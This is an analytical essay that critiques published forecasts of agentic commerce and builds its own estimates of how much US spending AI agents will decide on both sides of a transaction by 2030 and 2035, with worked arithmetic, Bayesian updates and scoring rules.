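Published forecasts of US online retail sales involving AI agents in 2030 range from $190 billion to $1 trillion. Much of the gap comes from differences in what forecasters count, and several include purchases in which a person still decides. Almost none cover transactions with AI agents on both sides.

Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* (2025) puts agents' share of US online retail at 10% in its likely case and 20% in its optimistic case. Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) puts it at 15% to 25%. Both imply total US online sales of about $2 trillion in 2030, so the top figure of $1 trillion in McKinsey's *The agentic commerce opportunity* would be about half of the total. Edgar, Dunn & Company's *Acquirers Should Act Now to Position as Agentic Commerce Native* gives a global forecast, as does Juniper Research, whose figures appear in Hello Partner's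 *Agentic Commerce Users Could Reach 1.3 Billion Globally by 2031*. Gartner (2025) forecasts buying by businesses, and EMARKETER has a figure for 2026.

| Forecaster | Published | Forecast | What counts | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | October 2025 | Up to $1 trillion in the US and $3–5 trillion worldwide by 2030 | Revenue that agents "orchestrate" | Advises retailers |
| Bain | December 2025 | $300–500 billion, 15–25% of US online sales, by 2030 | Purchases that agents start, influence or complete | Advises retailers |
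| Morgan Stanley | December 2025 | $190–385 billion, 10–20% of US online sales, by 2030 | Spending through AI shopping assistants | Sells research to investors |
| Gartner | October 2025 | 90% of business buying, with over $15 trillion passing through agent exchanges, by 2028 | Buying that agents "intermediate" | Sells research to companies |
| EMARKETER | By early 2026 | $20.9 billion, 1.5% of online retail, in 2026 | Sales through AI platforms | Sells research to marketers |
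| Juniper, in Hello Partner | Mid-2026 | $8 billion in 2026 and $3.5 trillion in 2031 | Purchases that agents decide on and make | Sells the data and ranks suppliers |
| Edgar, Dunn & Company | April 2026 | $2.9 trillion, 29% of online retail, by 2030 | Purchases completed using an agent or language model | Advises payment companies |

All seven forecasters have customers who want to hear about a large new market. Juniper also ranks companies that supply agent payments, and Mastercard advertises its first place in that ranking. These interests are a reason to check the definitions closely, though they don't make the figures wrong.

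The definitions have also shifted while the numbers stayed the same. McKinsey first wrote that global revenue could reach "as high as" $3 trillion to $5 trillion, but in its later article on the automation curve it expects the same range "even under moderate scenarios". Bain's definition includes purchases that agents merely influence, yet Bain concludes on the same page that AI will complete up to a quarter of online transactions. By May 2026, Briggs (2026), in *Bain and Company*, reported the same $300–500 billion as "fully agentic commerce", which is a far bolder forecast. If, to use an invented figure, agents completed only one in ten of the purchases in Bain's original definition, they would complete 1.5% to 2.5% of US online sales.

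Surveys can also fail to separate purchases people make with AI's help from purchases agents make for them. Morgan Stanley estimates that 23% of Americans, or about 60 million adults, bought something using AI in a single month of late 2025. Agents placed only about 1/200 as many orders on Forter's network that season as a year later, so nearly all of those people must have paid for the goods themselves.

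### Working back to the starting level

A forecast for 2030 that comes with a growth rate also implies a figure for today, which a forecaster can check. Edgar, Dunn & Company expects growth of 185% a year from 2026 to 2030, so spending multiplies by 2.85 each year. The implied level for 2026 is

$2.9 trillion / 2.85⁴ = $44 billion.

Agents placed orders worth about 0.1% of online consumer spending in late November 2026, with a plausible range of 0.03% to 0.3%. If world online retail is about $7 trillion a year (a round assumption), that share would equal $7 billion over a full year, with a range of $2 billion to $21 billion. The actual total for 2026 must be lower, since Muse launched only in September.

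A separate check gives a higher figure, but still less than a third of $44 billion. The annual State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) cites the founder of the shopping agent Instinct, who reported about $1 billion in annual transactions. Instinct placed 8% of agent orders on Forter's network over 90 days. If it had the same share everywhere, all agents would handle about $12.5 billion a year.

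Counting every AI-influenced sale would far exceed the forecast's starting figure, since Salesforce expected $75.8 billion of those in Cyber Week alone. Sales through AI platforms are much closer to it. EMARKETER's $20.9 billion appears to cover only the United States, and if the rest of the world spent about as much, the total would be about $42 billion. Edgar, Dunn & Company defines agentic commerce as transactions completed "with the use of an AI agent or an LLM", which could include buying shoes that someone finds in ChatGPT and pays for herself. But Beresford (2026), writing as a director of the company, says in *The shift to agentic commerce and its impact on the next decade* that the 29% means purchases that agents complete. By his definition, the forecast's starting figure is probably at least six times too high.

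If agents' purchases started at $7 billion and grew at the same rate, they would reach about $460 billion in 2030, or 4.6% of online retail instead of 29%. A 29% share isn't impossible, but to get there from 0.1% in four years, the odds of an agent placing an order would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year, slightly faster than the 1.7-fold to fourfold range based on older technologies.

Edgar, Dunn & Company has already revised its starting level once. In spring 2025, its *What is agentic commerce?* put the market at $136 billion that year, growing 67% a year to $1.7 trillion in 2030, which implied $227 billion in 2026. The newer forecast cuts the 2026 level by about four-fifths but raises the 2030 level by 70%, so its growth rate is almost three times as high. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the first estimated the "total addressable market" for purchases that agents initiate.

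Juniper's forecast of $8 billion for 2026 is much closer to what payment companies have measured, although it includes purchases by businesses. Its forecast for the number of purchases fits those measurements less well. According to Pipeline's *Agentic Commerce Transactions to Hit 120 Billion by 2031*, Juniper expects 620 million transactions in 2026, or about $13 each. Agent orders on Forter's network averaged $218 in the peak season, and at that price $8 billion would pay for only about 37 million orders. Small orders through Chinese assistants, such as those paid with Alipay, could explain the difference, but only if agents made them autonomously, as Juniper's definition requires.

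The growth Juniper forecasts comes mostly from higher spending per user. Fewer than 300 million users would spend at least $27 each in 2026, and 1.3 billion users would spend about $2,700 each in 2031. The number of users would rise more than fourfold, and spending per user would rise up to 100-fold. Companies' purchases raise the 2031 average, but the forecast still requires people who try an agent to start using it for much of their shopping, which people who tried voice shopping did not do.

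Gartner gives no growth rate for business buying, but its survey provides a starting level. In August and September 2025, 45% of 646 business buyers said they had used AI in a recent purchase (Gartner, 2026). If "intermediated" means that AI helped at some point, the odds would have to grow about 2.1-fold a year for the share to reach 90% by the end of 2028, which is well within the normal range for AI tools. If it means that an agent decides, the starting level for US goods is nearer 0.05%, and the odds would have to grow about 130-fold a year.

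Gartner's $15 trillion figure presumably covers only the business spending that goes through what Gartner calls agent exchanges. It can't be 90% of all business spending, because the world total would then be under $17 trillion, and US manufacturers and wholesalers alone sell $14.4 trillion of goods a year.

### From the buyer's side to both sides

Forecasters have concentrated on buyers' agents because their clients want to know how customers will find them and pay. Payment companies can sometimes tell that an agent started a payment, but they can't see whether a model on the shop's side chose the price. Sellers' agents are also rarer. L.E.K. Consulting (2026) describes AI systems that represent both buyers and sellers as the frontier of commerce, and places most businesses at a stage where people still start most processes. Edgar, Dunn & Company (2025) likewise expects payments between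 agents to come later, after banks and card networks have built the infrastructure.

Gartner's forecast comes closest to covering transactions with AI agents on both sides. It predicts that 20% of monetary transactions will be "programmable" by 2030 and links this to negotiation between machines. Programmable money can carry conditions, such as releasing a payment only on delivery. A person can still decide to spend it, so the 20% is not a forecast of the share of decisions made by AI agents.

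Converting a buyer-side forecast into a joint share means removing purchases that agents only influence and those that a person approves, then multiplying by the seller-side share and the matching ratio. Morgan Stanley's likely case is 10% of US online retail. If agents complete all of those purchases and people approve 71% of them, as they may now, a program decides for the buyer in 2.9% of online sales. The broad count treats ordinary checkouts as programs, so the joint share on that count is also about 2.9%.

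If an AI agent decided for the shop in a tenth of all sales and the two sides were paired at random (both invented assumptions), the joint share on the narrow count would be 0.29%. With a fifth of retail sales online, the joint share of all retail would be about 0.6% on the broad count and 0.06% on the narrow one. A headline figure of 10% is therefore compatible with joint shares from 0.06% to 2.9%.

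### Forecasts that have come due

People have expected markets of software agents for 30 years. In 1996, Anthony Chavez and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab described Kasbah, an online marketplace where agents bought and sold for their owners. A seller gave her agent a target price, a minimum price and a deadline, and the agent lowered its asking price as the deadline approached. Anthropic's staff market had much the same design, with language models in place of fixed bargaining rules.

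In 2000, Jeffrey Kephart, James Hanson and Amy Greenwald envisioned billions of software agents trading with people and with each other. Their simulations at IBM showed that pricing programs could undercut one another until prices were very low, then raise prices sharply and start again. Pricing programs did become common, and so did comparison sites, but the sites left the purchase to a person. Kephart and colleagues gave no date for their vision, so nobody can score it as wrong.

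Gartner (2014) predicted that mobile assistants acting alone would carry out more than $2 billion of online shopping a year by the end of 2016. Gartner's assumptions look modest: 2.5% of mobile users, which implies 40 million people, would trust an assistant with $50 a year. The forecast was almost certainly wrong. Two years after the deadline, Americans spent about $2.1 billion through smart speakers, but they still told the speaker what to order.

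Gartner (2016) predicted that "smart machines" would make 5% of online purchases in China in 2020. In Gartner's first stage of machine buying, a person told a device to place an order, so the forecast may have counted purchases over which people had a good deal of control. Even so, agents placed well under 1% of online orders in 2026.

Whether a third prediction came true depends on what counts as an autonomous agent. Gartner (2015) expected "autonomous software agents outside of human control" to take part in 5% of all economic transactions by 2020. Gartner excluded programs tied to human-controlled systems and had in mind agents that would hold their own money. By that definition, the share in 2020 was close to zero. If trading algorithms and advertising auctions counted, the share had probably passed 5% before Gartner published the forecast.

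The State of AI Report made a more careful prediction in 2025 that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from agentic checkout and that spending on advertising to AI agents would reach $5 billion. Its *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* excluded sales that AI only influenced and specified what would count as evidence, such as a statement in a retailer's earnings report. At the time, the newsletter article *The Year AI Went Industrial* listed the 5% among predictions that mostly seemed "like matters of course". A year later, the State of AI Report graded its prediction a miss, having established neither figure.

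That miss is weak evidence about whether 5% will come later. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 graded predictions since 2018, and finds that its misses were more often wrong about timing than direction.

With the forecast of $40 billion in voice shopping by 2022, that makes five dated predictions about machine buyers, and none seems to have come true in the sense its author intended. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to turn such a record into a probability, adds one success and one failure, giving (0 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 14%, as the chance that the next prediction comes true on time. The true chance could be higher, since the five are not a random sample and three of them came from one company within 16 months. Still, a forecaster should need good evidence before giving a published 2030 figure for agents' purchases a better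 than even chance.

### Why forecasts of AI were too low

Forecasts of AI progress, by contrast, have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

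Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. Todd chose which forecasts to score, including his own, so his article isn't a complete survey, but selection alone is unlikely to explain errors this large.

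Errors were smaller for measures that depend on how people use AI. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. In odds, that forecast was off by a factor of 1.4, compared with 33 for Todd's FrontierMath forecast, although part of the difference may come from how far ahead each forecast looked. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

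Revenue is a closer measure of delegation than test scores, which a laboratory can raise without anyone outside it changing their habits. But people and companies can pay for a tool that informs their decisions and still make every decision themselves. Capability and revenue could therefore exceed the forecasts while delegation falls short of them.

Todd's correction therefore applies to forecasts of what agents will be able to buy, but much less to forecasts of how often people will let them. One of the State of AI Report's open predictions for 2027 is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for agents' purchases. That prediction is more directly relevant to delegation.

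## Building and updating the estimate

On the narrow count, AI agents transacting with each other will probably make about 0.045% of US economic decisions, measured by value, at the end of 2030, with an 80% chance that the share will be between 0.002% and 0.8%. On the broad count, which includes companies' automatic reordering, the share is already about 3% and will probably be near 4.5% by then. These are original estimates, and many of the inputs are guesses, but anyone can redo the arithmetic with different inputs.

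The forecast targets the shares in the fourth quarters of 2027, 2030 and 2035, to match the starting data, which come from the weeks around Black Friday. It covers the United States because official statistics exist for most of the spending there. The main estimates leave out financial trading and advertising auctions, which are so large that everything else would barely affect the totals.

### How much each sector counts

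| Sector | Value per year | Decisions per year |
|---|---|---|
| Online retail | $1.33 trillion | 13.6 billion |
| Other consumer spending | $20.9 trillion | 209 billion (guess) |
| Procurement of goods | $14.4 trillion | 2.9 billion (guess) |
| Job screening | None | 3.4 billion (guess) |
| Machine payments | About $20 million | 26 million |
| Currency trading | $100 trillion (guess) | Not estimated |
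| Ad auctions | $68 billion | 9.9 trillion |

The online retail figure is the total for the four quarters to September 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) gives $318.0 billion and $326.7 billion for the first two quarters, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows* (2026) gives $341.8 billion and $347.3 billion for the last two. Sampling error is about 4% either way, too small to matter here. Dividing the total by $98, Forter's figure for the average direct purchase, gives the number of orders.

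US consumers were spending $22.25 trillion a year in July 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCE)* (2026). Subtracting online retail leaves $20.9 trillion. This figure is somewhat too high because it includes the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. The number of payments is based on an assumed average of $100 per payment.

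The procurement figure is based on 2019 sales by manufacturers and wholesalers and leaves out the services that companies buy. Dividing those sales by an assumed $5,000 per order gives the number of orders. Service firms' electronic revenue was $1.3 trillion in 2019, or 7.6% of their total revenue, which implies a total of about $17 trillion. Consumers paid much of that, so adding the full amount would count their purchases twice.

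The screening figure assumes that employers refill 7.08 million openings every month and receive 40 applications for each, far fewer than the 254 on Greenhouse. The currency figure is based on a US share of one-fifth of the world's $2 trillion in daily spot trading, over 250 trading days.

### Starting shares, growth and ceilings

Each range below has an 80% chance of containing the true value, with a 10% chance that the value is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher. Growth is the yearly increase in the log-odds of the buyer-side share while that share is far below its ceiling. For screening, the applicant counts as the buyer.

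| Sector | Buyer-side share now | Seller-side share now | Matching ratio | Growth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online retail | 0.03% (0.0075–0.12%) | 100% | 1 | 0.9 (0.3–1.5) | 25% (8–60%) |
| Other consumer spending | 0.001% (0.00025–0.004%) | 50% | 2 | 0.9 (0.3–1.5) | 5% (1.5–20%) |
| Procurement, broad | 11% (4–21%) | 24% | 3 | 0.12 (0.03–0.25) | 50% (30–80%) |
| Procurement, narrow | 0.05% (0.005–0.5%) | 0.01% | 200 | 0.7 (0.2–1.2) | 25% (8–60%) |
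| Job screening, broad | 10% (3–30%) | 30% (10–80%) | 1.5 | 0.3 (0–0.7) | 60% |
| Machine payments | 100% | 100% | 1 | Payments double yearly (no growth to tripling) | None |
| Currency trading | 65% | 65% | 1 | Held level | 90% |
| Ad auctions | 100% | 100% | 1 | Held level | 100% |

All the ceilings and the currency shares are guesses. So are the seller-side share for other consumer spending and the growth figures for narrow procurement, screening and machine payments. The other inputs are based on at least some data.

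For online retail, the starting share covers purchases that nobody approves. It could be wrong by a factor of four because agents' share of spending and the fraction of their purchases that people approve are both uncertain. Growth of 0.9 a year in the log-odds means the odds multiply by about 2.5 each year. Shopify reported a 3.3-fold yearly rise in sales through AI shopping agents (Ehsan, 2026, *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*), but gave no dollar figure, and the total may include sales that a person completed.

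Other recent data show much faster growth. Agents' spending through Stripe reached 115 times its September 1 level, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026), but like Forter's 16-fold rise in orders, this covers too short a period to extend for four years. A more useful Stripe figure is that 41% of people who bought through agents over the Black Friday weekend were first-time users. The other 59% had done so before, which is a better sign than voice shopping gave, although it doesn't show what fraction of earlier users came back.

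The low growth figure of 0.3 reflects the possibility that agent shopping could fall short of expectations, as voice shopping did. The ceiling of 25% allows for people who enjoy shopping or refuse to delegate, and for shops that keep agents out.

**Other consumer spending** includes agents' flight bookings, because official retail figures exclude online travel services and ticket agencies. Travel made up more than 40% of agents' spending through Stripe in early and mid-November. If agents' retail purchases total $1.3 billion a year and travel adds two-thirds as much, their travel spending is about $0.9 billion, or 0.004% of this sector. People probably approve 71% of that spending, which leaves 0.001% of the sector spent without human approval. The ceiling is low because households seldom reconsider their rent or choose a doctor by price. The matching ratio is 2 because agents can complete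 a purchase only where the seller's system accepts orders automatically, so the other side is always a program (50% × 2 = 100%).

**Procurement.** Online orders made up 12% of US manufacturers' shipments in 1999, according to the first official figures, reproduced in the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's *Census Bureau Surveys Online Business*. The U.S. Census Bureau put the share at 67.3% in 2018, which implies log-odds growth of 0.14 a year. The bureau's later series starts from 18.1% and gives 0.12. Growth has since stopped, so the low figure is only 0.03. These rates measure the spread of online ordering, and automated decisions may spread at a different speed.

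For the narrow count, a forecast also needs the chance that the seller has an AI agent when the buyer does. This is the seller-side share times the matching ratio, or 0.01% × 200 = 2% in procurement. The forecast also uses 2% for retail and other purchases because no better figure is available. The guesses for later years are 3% in 2027 (range 1–10%), 12% in 2030 (3–35%) and 40% in 2035 (10–70%). Growth is slow at first because merchants are reluctant to let AI control prices. On the broad count, the figure for procurement stays at 72% (50–90%).

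**Screening and machine payments.** General AI models probably handle both the applicant's and the employer's side in a little over a fifth of the automated screening decisions in the broad count. The forecast raises that share to 30% in 2027, 50% in 2030 and 80% in 2035 as older keyword filters disappear. These three figures are guesses. The forecast assumes no other change on the employer's side. For machine payments, it starts from the 2.2 million a month that remain on public ledgers after obvious loops are removed. The true starting number could be between 9 million and 350 million a year, depending mostly on how many of Solana's payments are real.

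### Online retail in 2030, by hand

With a starting share *b*₀, a ceiling *K* and growth *r*, the logistic curve gives the buyer-side share after *t* years as

*b* = *K* / (1 + (*K*/*b*₀ − 1) · e^(−*rt*)).

For the middle case, *K*/*b*₀ − 1 is 25/0.03 − 1, or 832. Four years of growth at 0.9 per year multiply the odds by e^3.6, or 36.6. Dividing 832 by 36.6 gives 22.7, and adding 1 gives 23.7. The share after four years is therefore 25% / 23.7, or 1.05%.

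| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 0.0075% | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Yearly growth | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Ceiling | 8% | 25% | 60% |
| Growth multiplier over four years | 3.3 | 36.6 | 403 |
| Share in late 2030 | 0.025% | 1.05% | 27% |

The 1.05% is also the broad agent-to-agent share, since every checkout counts. Multiplying by 12% gives a narrow share of 0.13%.

The range from 0.025% to 27% is much wider than an 80% interval. If the three inputs are independent, the chance that all of them exceed their high values is one in a thousand. A better interval comes from changing one input at a time. Raising growth alone to 1.5 makes the result 7.8 times larger, raising the starting share makes it 3.6 times larger, and raising the ceiling adds only 2%. The natural logarithms of those multiples are 2.05, 1.27 and 0.02. Independent effects combine through their squares:

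√(2.05² + 1.27² + 0.02²) = 2.41.

Since e^2.41 is about 11, the top of the interval is 11 times the middle figure, or 12%. The same steps downwards give 0.07%.

### From one sector to the economy

A computer simulation does this more exactly. It draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the share, and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The median is the middle result, and the 80% interval runs from the 1,000th lowest to the 1,000th highest.

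The simulation must allow growth in different sectors to be correlated. Suppose growth in each of three sectors has a 10% chance of being high. All three are high in one run out of a thousand if the simulation draws them independently, but in one run out of ten if a single cause drives them all. For example, a court ruling that made banks refund agents' mistakes would encourage people to let agents buy shoes, flights and data in the same year. A simple way to model this is to add two random numbers to each sector's growth in each run, one shared by all sectors and one drawn separately for that sector.

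The estimates below use the hand method instead of a simulation. This method varies the growth rates of all sectors together, then their starting shares, then their ceilings, then the sellers' side, and combines the four effects by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The count shares also allow for the guessed numbers of decisions being wrong by a factor of two.

| Original estimates: median (80% interval) | Late 2027 | Late 2030 | Late 2035 |
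|---|---|---|---|
| Value, broad | 3.4% (1.2–7%) | 4.5% (1.6–9%) | 8% (3–20%) |
| Value, narrow | 0.0013% (0.0001–0.02%) | 0.045% (0.002–0.8%) | 2.8% (0.03–10%) |
| Count, broad | 0.2% (0.05–1.2%) | 0.6% (0.1–6%) | 9% (0.2–80%) |
| Count, narrow | 0.03% (0.002–0.2%) | 0.1% (0.01–1.2%) | 4% (0.05–45%) |

The medians are also approximate, because they come from the middle inputs. The upper limits for value in 2035 are slightly higher than the 17% and 8% the hand method gives, because that method doesn't account for a high ceiling mattering more when growth is fast.

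Almost all of the broad value share in 2030 is purchases that companies' reordering software makes from suppliers' software, much as it does today. The narrow row is the relevant one for readers interested in AI agents.

The count share for 2035 is nearly useless as a forecast because it depends so heavily on the assumed growth rate. If machine payments double every year, they reach about 14 billion in 2035, roughly as many as today's online retail orders. If they triple every year, they pass 500 billion and outnumber all other decisions in the table except ad auctions.

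Adding currency trading would raise today's broad share by value from 3% to about 30%, if programs are on both sides of 42% of that trading (65% × 65%). The 30% figure would depend almost entirely on two guesses about the currency market. Adding ad auctions would raise the broad share by value by only about 0.2 percentage points, but would raise the broad share by number to about 98%.

### Which inputs move the result

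The table shows the narrow value share when one kind of input moves from its low to its high value in every sector.

| Input | Share in 2030 | Share in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 0.006–0.32% | 0.7–4.8% |
| Growth | 0.006–0.29% | 0.06–5.4% |
| Chance that the seller has an AI agent | 0.011–0.13% | 0.7–4.9% |
| Ceiling | 0.042–0.045% | 1.3–4.1% |

For the 2030 estimate, today's level matters as much as future growth, and most of the uncertainty about today's level comes from procurement. If a survey found that AI agents already decide 0.5% of business purchases by value instead of 0.05%, the 2030 estimate would rise from 0.045% to about 0.3%. Such a survey could take place next year, before most of the growth to 2030 can be observed. For the 2035 estimate, growth matters most, and ceilings start to have an effect.

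The choice of reference class has an even larger effect. If currency trading were the only guide and 2026 corresponded to 2003, when EBS admitted programs, the broad agent-to-agent share of online retail would be about 8% in late 2030, the same as the share of euro-dollar trading in 2007. A straight line between the 2007 and 2017 currency trading shares gives about 35% for 2035. If the spread of online retail itself were the only guide, the odds would grow 17% a year, and the share would be 0.06% in 2030 and 0.12% in 2035. The two figures for 2030 differ by a factor of about 150. The middle estimate of 1.05% lies between them, and anyone who finds one history much more convincing than the other has reason to move the estimate towards the figure it gives.

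### Mistakes to check for

Optimistic inputs can each look reasonable and still combine into an estimate that is too high. The 27% in the hand calculation came from three inputs, each just within the plausible range. Forecasters make the opposite error when they multiply many pessimistic probabilities as if they were independent, even though one success would make the next more likely.

Counting sales that AI only influenced as decisions made by AI can greatly inflate the share. Salesforce forecast that AI would influence 21% of Cyber Week sales, about 700 times the estimated 0.03% that agents bought without approval.

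Forecasters can also easily forget that the seller must be an agent too. Reporting the 1.05% buyer-side share for 2030 as the narrow agent-to-agent share would make the estimate about eight times too high.

Intervals that are too narrow are harder to notice, because each input may have a careful argument behind it. A forecaster can check for them by testing whether a plausible surprise fits inside the range. Lichtenberg reports that Ndidi Oteh, who runs the marketing and design business Accenture Song, said agents could make 10% of holiday purchases in 2027. If people still approved 71% of those, 2.9% of holiday purchases would go through without approval, about 40 times the middle estimate of 0.07% for that year. The ranges above give this outcome a chance of about one in a thousand, which is too confident for a model with so many guesses. A chance of 1% would be more sensible. If it happened,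 the forecaster should rebuild the model, because no adjustment to a single input could explain the result.

### What would change the estimate

Updates are easier to calculate for a yes-or-no question, such as whether in late 2030 AI agents will make at least 3% of US online retail purchases, by value, without a person's approval. The intervals above imply a probability of about 30% that they will.

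Suppose that by the end of 2027 a popular assistant lets people set a budget instead of approving each purchase, and half of its regular shoppers do so. A forecaster might judge that this has a 60% chance of happening in worlds where the claim turns out true, and a 20% chance in worlds where it turns out false. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those chances:

(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.60 / 0.20) = 1.29.

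Odds of 1.29 correspond to a probability of 56%. If the deadline passes without the change, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.80, and the probability falls to 18%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must equal the original 30%. The change has a 32% chance of happening by the deadline, and 0.32 × 56% + 0.68 × 18% ≈ 30%.

The other ratios here are also judgements, set down in advance so that a forecaster can't choose them to suit the news.

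| What happens by the end of 2027 | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Black Friday weekend spending through Stripe exceeds $200 million | 4 | 63% |
| Half of a popular assistant's regular shoppers use budgets | 3 | 56% |
| A large card network refunds agents' mistakes by default | 2 | 46% |
| Amazon admits an outside shopping agent | 1.5 | 39% |
| Thieves steal a large sum through a popular agent | 0.5 | 18% |
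| Agents' Black Friday weekend spending through Stripe stays below $40 million | 0.25 | 10% |

The thresholds for Stripe are ten times and twice the $20 million recorded in 2026. A forecaster shouldn't multiply several of the likelihood ratios together, because one event can make another more likely. Budgets, for example, would raise spending through Stripe, so seeing both is weaker evidence than seeing two independent events.

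If employers were legally required to confirm every rejection, screening would add nothing to the count shares, and the narrow count share for 2030 would fall by about 70%, from 0.1% to roughly 0.03%. The value share wouldn't change.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 30% forecast scores 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

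For an 80% interval, the interval score is the interval's width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. The factor of ten is 2 divided by the 20% chance of a miss. These shares cover several powers of ten, so the score should use their base-10 logarithms. Otherwise, mistaking 0.01% for 0.1% would barely change the score.

The interval for online retail in 2030, 0.07% to 12%, has a width of log₁₀(12/0.07) = 2.23. If the result is 1%, the interval scores 2.23, and a rival forecast of 0.5% to 5% gets the lower, better score of 1.00. If the result is 12%, the first interval still scores 2.23, but the rival misses by log₁₀(12/5) = 0.38. The miss is multiplied by 10 and added to the width, so the rival scores 1.00 + 3.80 = 4.80.

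The twelve intervals in the combined table are not independent tests, because if people delegate to agents much faster than expected, most of the results will come in high. Separate forecasts for detergent, flights, spot freight and job applications, settled every year, would show sooner whether the intervals are too narrow.
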